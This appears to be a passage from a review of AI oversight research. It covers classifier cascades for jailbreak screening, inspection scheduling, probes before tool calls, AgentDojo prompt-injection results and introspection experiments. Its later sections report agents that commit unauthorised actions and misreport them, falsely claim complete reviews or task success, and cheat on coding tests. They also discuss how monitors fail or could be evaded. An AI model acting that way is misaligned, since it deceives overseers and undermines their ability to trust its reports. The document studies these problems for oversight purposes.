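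Anthropic's current safeguards follow this pattern, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on specialised chips that surveys how developers screen traffic. An earlier version used separate classifiers for everything users sent and everything Claude wrote. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased compute by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of real traffic. In the newer version, a probe screens all traffic and passes only what it flags to a stronger check, which examines the prompt and reply together.

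In Google's cascade for Gemini, a probe clears prompts that score below one threshold and flags those that score above a higher one, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the ones in between. Kramár and colleagues report that the cascade made fewer weighted errors when Flash read about 8% of the prompts than Flash did when it read them all. They also report that the cascade beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8% of average-length prompts to Flash would alone cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the two figures probably come from different threshold settings, or the prompts that Flash read were shorter than average.

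Because attacks are rare, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, which moves the band away from the median and towards high scores. Passing more prompts to Flash than the best setting did increased the error, presumably because Flash's answer then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more often right. These results are quite uncertain, since most of the settings have overlapping error bars and the researchers chose the best one using the test results. The cascade is also designed to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, so the results don't show how well the same design would find faults inside a model.

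The later stages can be more complex probes instead of language models. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), each stage adds more complicated combinations of activations to a linear probe, and a case moves to the next stage only if the current one is uncertain. The cascade was often as accurate as the full probe while using only slightly more computation than the linear one.

By contrast, according to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use outside the company for signs of misalignment and acknowledges that this takes significant computing. Such a policy makes sense when a missed fault is so harmful that even cases without an alarm are worth inspecting. For the coding agent, L would have to be above about 456.

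A company may also set a required level of reliability and look for the cheapest way to reach it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that audit patient records. The agents stated their confidence in each verdict, and a policy used that confidence to decide which verdicts to send to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate, so it probably needed more review because its confidence was a worse guide to its mistakes.

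Both shares are surprisingly high, though. If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing about 12% of cases at random would raise the average from 72.8% to 76%. Part of the additional review is probably a safety margin, because each policy had to pass a statistical test on cases the researchers had held back. Some of it may also compensate for reviewers' mistakes.

### Choosing one system out of several

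Ranking works when the overseer can decide each case separately. A company that must choose one of several AI systems to deploy has a different problem, because finding a good one makes it less useful to inspect the rest. The economist Martin Weitzman published the solution in 1979, and Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, restate it. Let X be the unknown value of a system and c the price of finding it out. The system's reservation value σ is the number for which

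E[max(X − σ, 0)] = c

If the company already had an option worth σ, it would be indifferent about inspecting this system. The optimal rule is to inspect systems in descending order of σ and stop once the best value found exceeds the σ of every uninspected system.

Suppose system A is worth 100 if sound and has a 50% chance of being sound, while system B is worth 70 and has a 90% chance. A faulty system is worth nothing, and an inspection costs 10. B is worth more on average (63 against 50), but A has the higher reservation value (80 against 59). The company should therefore inspect A first and inspect B only if A is faulty. This order earns 66.5 on average, compared with 61.5 if the company starts with B.

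Weitzman's rule assumes that the company must inspect a system before deploying it. If inspection were optional, the company would do better to deploy B unchecked once A proved faulty, unless deploying a faulty system costs more than 100. Hajiaghayi and colleagues note that the general problem with optional inspection is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always finds the best policy.

### A system that can become faulty while it runs

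A fault in a long-running agent can arise at one point and then persist. For example, the coding agent might save a mistaken note about which files it may delete and keep relying on it. Let h be the probability that a sound system becomes faulty during a task. After each task without a check, the overseer's belief rises from p to

p + (1 − p)h

If a system is known to be sound at the start and has a probability h of becoming unsound on each task, the probability that it is unsound after n tasks is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, or about hn when hn is small. With h = 0.001, this probability reaches 5.1% after 52 tasks and 9.5% after 100.

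A clean inspection lowers the belief to

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If an inspection has 80% sensitivity and no false alarms, a clean result lowers the overseer's belief from 5.1% to 1.1%. The next interval therefore starts at 1.1% instead of zero. If the overseer inspects every 52 tasks and always gets a clean result, the belief eventually settles into a cycle, rising from 1.3% to 6.3% between inspections and falling back to 1.3% after each one.

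To find the best interval, let l be the loss per task while the system is faulty and T the number of tasks between inspections. Suppose that there are no false alarms and that finding a fault leads to a complete repair. A fault is about equally likely to arise anywhere in the interval, so on average it lasts T/2 tasks until the next inspection. An inspection with sensitivity s needs 1/s attempts on average to find it, which adds 1/s − 1 further intervals. The fault therefore lasts about

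T/2 + (1/s − 1)T = T(1/s − 1/2)

tasks. Adding the price of the inspections gives an average loss per task of

c/T + h l T (1/s − 1/2)

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest at

T = √( c / (h l (1/s − 1/2)) )

With c = 1, h = 0.001 and l = 0.5, the overseer should inspect every 63 tasks if the inspection is perfect and every 52 if its sensitivity is 80%. The loss per task is 0.032 with the perfect inspection and 0.039 with the weaker one. Without inspections, the system would eventually become faulty and lose 0.5 on every task from then on.

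The approximation works while hT is small. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the estimates. An overseer who underestimates the fault rate fourfold will choose an interval twice as long as the best one, which increases the loss by only 25%. Overestimating the rate fourfold halves the interval and increases the loss by the same amount.

The system is sound at most inspections, so false alarms add an expected loss of about fS to each one, and c becomes c + fS. With a 5% false-alarm rate and S = 10, the interval for the 80% inspection lengthens from 52 to 63 tasks.

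The best interval depends more on whether an inspection that misses a fault could find it the next time. The formula assumes that each attempt has an independent 80% chance of finding a fault. If the inspection instead finds 80% of faults on the first attempt and can never find the rest, repeating it sooner doesn't help to find them. The overseer should then inspect about every 71 tasks and deal with the undetectable faults in some other way, such as restarting the agent from a clean state. If the system can predict inspections made at a fixed interval, that is a reason to inspect at random times.

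### Using indicators between inspections

Operations researchers have studied the same trade-off in manufacturing. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) traces it to a 1964 method by Lindsay and Bishop for placing inspections along a production line. The method minimises the cost of inspections plus the penalties for defects that escape. In 1987, Tapiero extended such models to imperfect inspections. Maintenance engineers also use readings taken between inspections. If a machine starts to vibrate, they bring the next inspection forward.

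An overseer can do the same by scheduling inspections according to belief instead of the number of tasks. With a perfect inspection every 63 tasks, the belief is about 6% when the next inspection is due. If the coding agent's indicator raises an alarm only ten tasks after a clean inspection, the belief rises from 1% to 23%. That is above 6%, so the overseer should inspect immediately and restart the count if the result is clean.

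A fault is also less likely when the indicator hasn't signaled one, so scheduled inspections can be further apart. Suppose the indicator detects 60% of faults as soon as they arise and never detects the other 40%. Scheduled inspections are then needed only for that 40%, as if the fault rate were 0.0004 instead of 0.001. The best interval rises from 63 to 100 tasks if inspections are perfect, and from 52 to 82 if they have 80% sensitivity.

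An indicator that misses a fault on one task is likely to miss it on later tasks for the same reason, so the overseer should not count each task without an alarm as independent evidence that there is no fault. If the indicator had an independent 60% chance of detecting the fault on every task, a long run without alarms would reduce the overseer's belief that there is a fault almost to zero, and scheduled inspections would be pointless. The overseer can estimate how likely repeated misses are by running the indicator repeatedly on systems with known faults.

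False alarms partly replace scheduled inspections. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per task, a sound AI system triggers one about every 50 tasks. If the overseer inspects after each alarm, the company already pays for more inspections than under the original schedule, which required one every 52 or 63 tasks.

### Checking an agent before every action

The interval formula assumes that finding a fault also repairs it. Fayyazi and colleagues tested what happens to agents when this isn't true. Their probe reads an agent's activations just before a tool call and estimates whether the agent believes the action is unauthorised. They set the threshold to flag 10% of authorised critical actions. When the probe flags an action, the system discards the turn and steers the agent's activations away from violations while it writes a new one.

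The researchers first checked only one turn. They took about 200 points at which an agent had been about to commit a violation and had it write that turn again, with and without the check. For Gemma-4, an open model from Google, the check reduced violations in that turn from 41% to 5.5%. But when the agent continued for six more turns, 70% of the prevented violations happened after all. The figure was 59% to 65% for two other models, Qwen3.8 and Muse, but only 16% for gpt-oss.

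An evaluation that stopped after the checked turn would have credited the method with an 87% reduction on Gemma-4, most of which didn't last. The information and reasoning that had led the agent towards the violation were still in its context, so the next turn could easily lead there again. Checking every action worked better:

| Agent | One turn checked | Every action checked | Every action checked, with an approver |
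|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 41% → 5.5% | 68% → 15% | 70% → 9% |
| Qwen3.8 | 27% → 4% | 41% → 5% | 41% → 7% |
| Muse | 18% → 10% | 38% → 17% | 35% → 20% |
| gpt-oss | 69% → 51% | 77% → 63% | 78% → 60% |

The arrows show how the share of these points followed by a violation changed. The one-turn column counts only violations in that turn, while the other two also include the following turns. All the rates are high because the researchers chose points where the agent had already gone wrong once. In ordinary runs, the agents committed violations in 2% to 13% of episodes after reading that the action was unauthorised.

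Repeated checks also cause repeated false alarms. When every action was checked, Gemma-4 completed 94% of authorised tasks instead of 100%, and Qwen3.8 completed 91.5% instead of 96.5%. With an approver added, the system still makes the agent rewrite its turn after the first alarm in an episode, but after later alarms it asks the approver whether the action may go ahead. Both models' completion rates were then within half a percentage point of their rates without checks. Requests to the approver ranged from about one per 67 authorised episodes for gpt-oss to one per two for Muse.

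This is a cascade spread over time, and it can have another stage in which a person reviews unclear requests. The approver in the main experiment was a simulation that knew the true rule. Fayyazi and colleagues also tested a language model that had only the transcript, using recorded requests rather than live episodes. The model blocked legitimate work when told to deny unclear requests, but kept the full benefit when it could refer them to a person, who then saw a quarter of all requests.

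The probe was about as accurate as a monitor that read the agent's reasoning. At the moment of decision, the two had AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.944, and checks based on either prevented about the same number of violations. The probe's advantage is that it can run before every action. It took less than a tenth of a second, compared with 33 seconds for the monitor, which also used 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn.

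Preventing violations also prevented most of the false reports about them. Across three of the agents, the share of episodes in which the agent committed a violation and then misreported it fell from 9.6% to 1.1%. Attempts to make agents more honest after a violation were much less successful.

The probe depends on what the agent believes, which limits where it works. In AgentDojo, the attacker's planted instructions appear to come from the user, so the agent takes them to be authorised and the original probe raised no alert. After recalibration on 29 tasks, the probe cut the attack success rate from 11.7% to 5.7% on Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% on gpt-oss. The experiments used simulated tools, and none of the agents had been trained to evade the probe.

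### Where to place checks in a long task

Sometimes the overseer knows that a long task failed and wants to find out which step was responsible. Emadi studies this problem for production lines and for the reasoning of language models. If only the final result is checked, evidence about an early step fades with every later step, because good and bad beginnings increasingly lead to similar situations. Let η be the share of the difference that survives each step, and let Δ² measure how different good and bad versions of the step look immediately afterwards. The number of runs needed to tell them apart from a result d steps later is at least roughly

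1 / (η^d Δ²)

With n runs, the overseer can therefore trace a result back at most about

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps. For 10,000 runs with Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, the limit is about 47 steps, so a 50-step process needs at least one intermediate check. At η = 0.90, the limit is 72 steps and a final check may be enough.

An intermediate check reduces the number of steps that evidence has to last. If each step loses the same share of the evidence, the worst-case error depends on the longest stretch without a check. Spacing m checks evenly over H steps limits that stretch to H/(m + 1) steps, rounded up, which is the shortest possible. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing reduced the worst-case error by 40% to 47% compared with placing the checks early, late or at random.

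When some steps lose more of the difference than others, it is best to place each check as late as the evidence allows. With 1,000 runs and Δ² again at 0.2, one check can cover 50 steps if each step preserves 90% of the difference, but only 14 if each preserves 70%. Checks on an agent's work would therefore be closer together where many different actions lead to similar-looking results.

Repeating the task many times from the same point is a poor substitute for adding checks. If the outcomes have a correlation of ρ, any number of repetitions gives no more information than 1/ρ independent ones. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 among a language model's attempts at school mathematics problems, so even unlimited repetitions would give only as much information as about two independent attempts. Unless the number of checks grows almost in proportion to the length of the task, the number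 of runs needed soon becomes impractical.

These results are mostly mathematical, and the spacing experiment used artificial chains instead of real agents. They also concern tracing failures, not preventing them. If an agent takes 99 reversible steps and then deletes a customer's database, the most valuable check comes just before the deletion, even if that makes the spacing uneven. Fayyazi and colleagues place their probe before tool calls for this reason. An overseer who wants to both trace and prevent failures may need evenly spaced checks for tracing and additional ones before irreversible actions.

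The bill for a long task depends on how often it reaches a step that needs checking. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, express the expected cost per case as

c_A × (expected steps) + (c_H − c_A) × (expected steps passed to a person)

where c_A is the cost of a step that the agent takes alone and c_H the cost of one that a person handles. Steps that repeat count each time. In the records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company, the average case had 6.3 events, but one in a hundred had 24 or more and the longest had 990. If a person handles 10% of steps, chosen independently, a case with six steps has a 53% chance of finishing without any human involvement, and a case with 24 steps has only an 8% chance. A company that plans its staffing around the average case will therefore have too few reviewers when several long ones arrive together.

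## How well do AI systems know their own states?

An overseer can ask the coding agent whether a step failed instead of inspecting its internal state. Asking takes little computing, and the agent's activations may already contain the answer. But the reply is useful only if the agent represents its own state correctly, reports what it represents, and would have replied differently if its state had been different.

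### Three ways a self-report can fail

A self-model is a system's own representation of its state, and a self-report is what the system says about that state. Suppose a coding agent runs a test that fails. If the agent misreads the output and represents the test as passed, its self-model is wrong, so even an honest report will be false. If it represents the failure correctly but writes that every test passed, only the report is false.

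A report can also be true for the wrong reason. An agent might end every report with a warning that some tests may fail, because such warnings were rewarded in training. The warning is correct whenever a test has failed, but the failure didn't cause it, so the overseer learns nothing from it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) calls the missing property grounding, which means that the description would change if the state were different. His example of an ungrounded description is a model correctly describing itself as a transformer-based language model only because its developers trained it to say so.

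Lindsey adds two stricter requirements. The state must influence the report inside the model, so that the model isn't just inferring the state from its own earlier output. The model must also register the fact about its state before putting it into words. He has only indirect evidence that models meet the last requirement.

An agent can report its own state falsely because it is dishonest or because its self-model is wrong, and each failure needs a different remedy. Training an agent to be more honest doesn't correct a wrong self-model, for example. An overseer who sees only the false report can't tell which failure caused it.

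### Concept injection

To mark a self-report as right or wrong, a researcher has to know the true state. Lindsey gets round this difficulty by putting a known state into the model, a method called concept injection:

1. Prompt the model with "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract its average activations for other words. The difference v is a pattern that represents bread.
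2. Explain to the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in some trials.
3. While the model reads the question and answers it, add the pattern to its activations h at one layer, so that h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. Repeat the trial without an injection to count false positives.

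An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, claims a detection before mentioning the concept, and names the right concept. The order matters because a model injected with a concept, such as bread, tends to start talking about it and could then infer the injection from its own words.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in any of 100 trials without one, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%. Lindsey also injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no, and the model didn't say yes more often, so the injections weren't simply making it agreeable.

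In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept influenced the model's answer even though the model didn't report detecting it. Opus 4.1 also depended on having the set-up explained to it. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

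### Noticing a disturbance without knowing its content

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of injections but named the right concept in only 1% to 14% of trials. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses did not resemble the injected concepts, although they should have if the models had partial access to the content.

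Lederman and Mahowald then replaced the model's "Ok" earlier in the conversation with the injected word, such as "Bread". At every layer, this helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then infer, or guess, which concept was injected.

Their controls also show that the detection is fragile. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to say that another model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, it still detected real injections more often than it made these false claims, so some of the effect survives. The models made no false reports in trials without an injection,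 but Qwen had only 30 such trials, so its true false-positive rate could still be almost 10%.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Features in the layers after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion.

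The default "no" seems to come from the later stages of training. A version of Gemma with only its initial training claimed an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. In another open model, OLMo, false positives fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Such training may also teach models to deny having inner states. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. A denial from the altered model is therefore much better evidence that nothing was injected, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.39, compared with 0.89 for a denial from the original.

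*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that doesn't need a judge to interpret the answers. The researchers disturb one of ten labelled tokens, or none, and the model must give the disturbed token's label or answer "none". Three small open models picked the right token in 44% to 66% of trials with a disturbance, well above the 10% expected from guessing, and correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without one. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between label sets. The Llama model wrongly reported a disturbance in 3% of trials when the labels were letters in order, and in 87% when they were digits in random order. A false-positive rate of zero under one wording is therefore weak evidence about the rate under another.

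### Information that never reaches the answer

Zou and colleagues also found that a model's report can differ from its self-model. In the models they studied, a few attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) carry the position of the disturbance, and a different group in earlier layers influences whether the model reports a disturbance at all. When they reset the earlier group to its undisturbed values, the models answered "none" even though the position was still available.

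Something similar may happen without such interference. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, although its middle layers carried clear signs of the injection. These signs weakened in the final layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

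*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about concluding that these models know more than they report. The researchers disturbed one of nine sentences and compared the model's own answer about which one it was with a probe's. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance. By the end of its initial training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the disturbance entered at a later layer.

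The probe also worked on a network with random weights, where it found the sentence in 37% of trials against a chance rate of 11%. An untrained network has essentially no self-model, but the disturbance leaves a trace that spreads to later tokens, and a trained classifier can detect it. So when a probe detects a fault that the coding agent denies, this doesn't prove that the agent represented the fault as its own and hid it. The information may have been in the activations without the agent using it.

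### Whether detection amounts to introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the injection results. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so correct answers can't show which of the two the model detects. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a third kind of trial, in which nobody alters the activations but the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it.

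Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but both also reported an injection in many of the new trials. Singh and colleagues then let the models choose a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt. Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer "injection", while Qwen mostly said nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B failed in the same way.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internally caused change is a form of introspection, provided that the change causes the report and the model doesn't infer it from text. Their task uses the same text with and without an injection. Models were poor at picking out a position when the concept words themselves replaced the candidate tokens, and they scored below chance when given random disturbances of the same size, so neither unusual text nor the size of the disturbance explains the result. Lindsey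 injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence, and models could both name the "thought" and copy out the sentence. They evidently don't entirely confuse injected thoughts with text, but Lindsey's task tells the model which one to report, whereas Singh and colleagues ask it to work out which kind of disturbance occurred.

Singh and colleagues don't claim that models lack introspection. They think developers could probably train models to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart, and that demonstrating real self-monitoring would require evidence from a model's internal organisation as well as its answers. An overseer doesn't need to settle whether models can introspect. The third condition shows that strange prompts cause false alarms, which matters in practice because coding agents read a lot of strange text.

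### Does a model know itself better than others do?

If a model has privileged access to its own states, meaning access that outsiders lack, it should describe itself better than another model can from the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (2024) tests this by training one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and training a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same record. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did. This advantage also held when the models swapped roles, so it wasn't just because one model was more capable.

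*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. Its experiments compare a model's answers to questions about sentences, such as whether they are grammatical, with the probabilities that it and other models assign to those sentences. A model's answers tend to agree with its own probabilities, but they also agree with those of similar models. When the researchers controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. An accurate self-report is therefore not evidence of introspection if a similar model would give the same answer.

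*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) turns this objection into a test. A model writes a sentence at a sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, and then judges whether that temperature was high or low. Other models make the same judgment from the same prompt and sentence. The first model has shown privileged access only if it judges more accurately than the others.

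Some apparent successes at self-knowledge don't require access to the model's activations. In a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier with access only to the input words predicted the labels as well as the model did. When they scrambled the labels to break their link with the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the baseline of always choosing the more common label.

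Supporters of privileged access can cite evidence that doesn't depend on labels of this kind. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation of its answer helps an observer predict the model's other answers. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In every family tested, the model's own explanations helped more. Models that reason in writing may have benefited from access to that reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing, also showed the advantage.

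*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because *Looking Inward* trained its models to predict themselves, while the study of grammar questioned models that had no such training. Perhaps models can acquire privileged access but don't have it for every subject. Privileged access also needn't involve a self-model. As Singh and colleagues point out, a model can predict its behaviour by in effect running through the situation and using its response as the prediction. That helps answer "what would you do if a test failed?", but it is less clear that it helps answer "did a test failure register three steps ago?"

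### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

A model can also learn a behaviour well before it can describe it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for fictional characters, each with randomly chosen preferences. One character might care a good deal about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. The training showed only the characters' choices, not their preferences. The researchers then asked the model to state in numbers how much each character cared about each feature.

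Early in training, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only about 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. Smaller models learned to choose just as well but never learned to report their weights accurately, and two of them reported preferences that were roughly the reverse of those their choices implied.

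Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the accurate reports were also grounded by measuring which parts of the trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. Across 32 pairs of models, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on the same layer. This suggests a way to test a self-report without knowing whether it is true, by checking whether it relies on the same parts of the weights as the behaviour. So far the method covers one kind of artificial preference, and the similarity separates the two groups on average but has not been shown to sort individual models reliably.

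### When the question changes the state

Asking a model about its state can change the state the overseer wants to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models. At every turn, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9 in a separate copy of the conversation. They read the probe over the response before the question and again just before the model gave its rating. For comparison, they also read it at the same point after the user's real next message.

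The rating question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the real next message. A neutral question about the length of the previous response shifted it by the same amount, so the disturbance doesn't depend on asking about feelings. The correlation between scores at the start of consecutive responses was normally 0.50, but it fell to 0.12 after a rating question.

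The ratings followed the state after the question had disturbed it more closely than the state before. Where there was a significant positive association, the probe score before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the score after it explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell. Ratings also weren't specific to the state being rated. They were most closely associated with that state's probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state.

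Part of the shift may come from the format, since the model is about to write a single digit instead of a normal reply. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. It also may not extend from moods to events such as a failed test, which also leaves a record in the conversation. Still, an overseer who wants to compare the agent's answer with a probe's reading can easily avoid the problem by saving the activations before asking.

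### Agents that report success after failing

In ordinary work, agents make false reports about things much easier to check than activations. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code, and describe how they had done it. All the files fitted within each model's context window, nothing was broken, and the prompts put no pressure on the agents. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

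| Agent | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Each agent had a record of which files it had opened in its context throughout, so it had the information it needed to report the gap.

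The rate of false success claims differs widely in other tasks. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. The agents claimed success in 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but in only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that outside verification reduces false claims, but telecom was the only domain with such checks, so something else about its tasks could explain the difference. In a separate set of tasks with personal apps, older models such as GPT-4o reported success in 76% of the failures for which they gave a verdict.

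False claims of success also mislead the monitors that read them. Advani tested whether five language models could recognise false success in the customer-service conversations. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.83. The language models treated confident closing words as evidence that the task was complete.

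When an agent's report is false, it is often unclear whether the agent misjudged its work or misreported it. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged message that it had gone through, and declared the task finished without checking the order. It probably misjudged its work, because the evidence it received was false. In a session annotated by Yang and colleagues, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to a branch and reported that it was done, but the request it was supposed to update was tracking a different branch. The agent had completed those steps but was mistaken about what they had achieved. Overstated success made up 69% of the false or unsupported claims in their collection.

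*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) concerns agents that act in simulated physical spaces. Some reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or they may treat "finished" as the normal way to stop, and their behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right. The opposite error was also common. One model reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them.

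### Training a model to describe itself

Developers usually reward a model for accurate statements about the world but seldom for accurate statements about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries to add a reward for the latter. Besides the usual user and assistant roles, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a third role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant. The observer uses the same weights and can draw on the assistant's activations, but its answers don't enter the assistant's context, so questioning it doesn't affect the conversation.

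Training has two stages. In the first, the observer learns from example answers. Some questions are about how the assistant will respond to a prompt, and the researchers check these answers against five sampled responses. Others are about a response the assistant wrote under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer has to infer the instruction. In the second stage, the observer reasons before answering and earns a reward for being right. For example, it estimates the probability r that the assistant would behave in a certain way if the prompt were slightly different. If the assistant does so in a fraction q of samples, the penalty is (r − q)², which is smallest when the estimate matches the true rate. In both stages, additional training keeps the assistant's answers close to the original model's.

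The researchers tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour that weren't in its training, including cheating on coding tasks, giving in to a user's opinion and claiming to have run code that never ran.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A different model reads the transcript | 0.828 |
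| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Two different models with the observer's training | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row is the paper's evidence for privileged access. Larger models trained on the same data but without the assistant's weights did far worse. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of privileged access, because an outside model with no special training reached 0.828 just by reading the transcripts, about 0.08 below the observer.

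If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an increase from 0.776 to 0.907 would raise detection from about 16% to 43% at a 2% false-alarm rate. That is a large gain, but the coding agent's invented indicator catches 60% at the same false-alarm rate.

The training also transferred to the assistant. When the researchers asked the retrained assistant follow-up questions, the AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892. They can't say whether the assistant had become better at describing itself or had changed its behaviour in ways that are easier to recognise. The second training stage was less successful. With written reasoning, the observer reached only 0.823, which was lower than its score without reasoning and about the same as that of a much larger outside model.

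These results come from one model, and the test for coding-task cheating had only 40 cases. The assistant didn't reason in writing during the tests, and none of the tests involved a model trained to have a hidden objective. The observer learned only from outward behaviour, so it may predict the assistant very well and still be unable to report states that never affect what the assistant writes. The paper also advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

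### What the rates imply for reports of faults

Self-reports missed most of what these experiments tested for. Opus 4.1 detected about 20% of injections, and the file-reviewing agents admitted about 20% of their incomplete reviews. These rates measure different things and match only by coincidence, but 20% is a reasonable figure to try for the coding agent. Suppose the company asks about every task, and the agent admits 20% of its concealed failures and never admits one that didn't happen. A denial then lowers the probability of a fault only from 1% to 0.8%.

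An admission of failure is much stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how often agents admit failures that didn't happen, which is hardly known. If an agent does this in 0.1% of sound tasks, an admission raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 67%. If it does so in 3% of them, the probability rises to only 6%, and 100 sound tasks without a false admission can't rule out a 3% rate. Smyth and colleagues didn't count how often agents that had opened every file claimed to have missed one. How the overseer should weigh a report against other evidence depends on both this rate and how often agents admit real failures.

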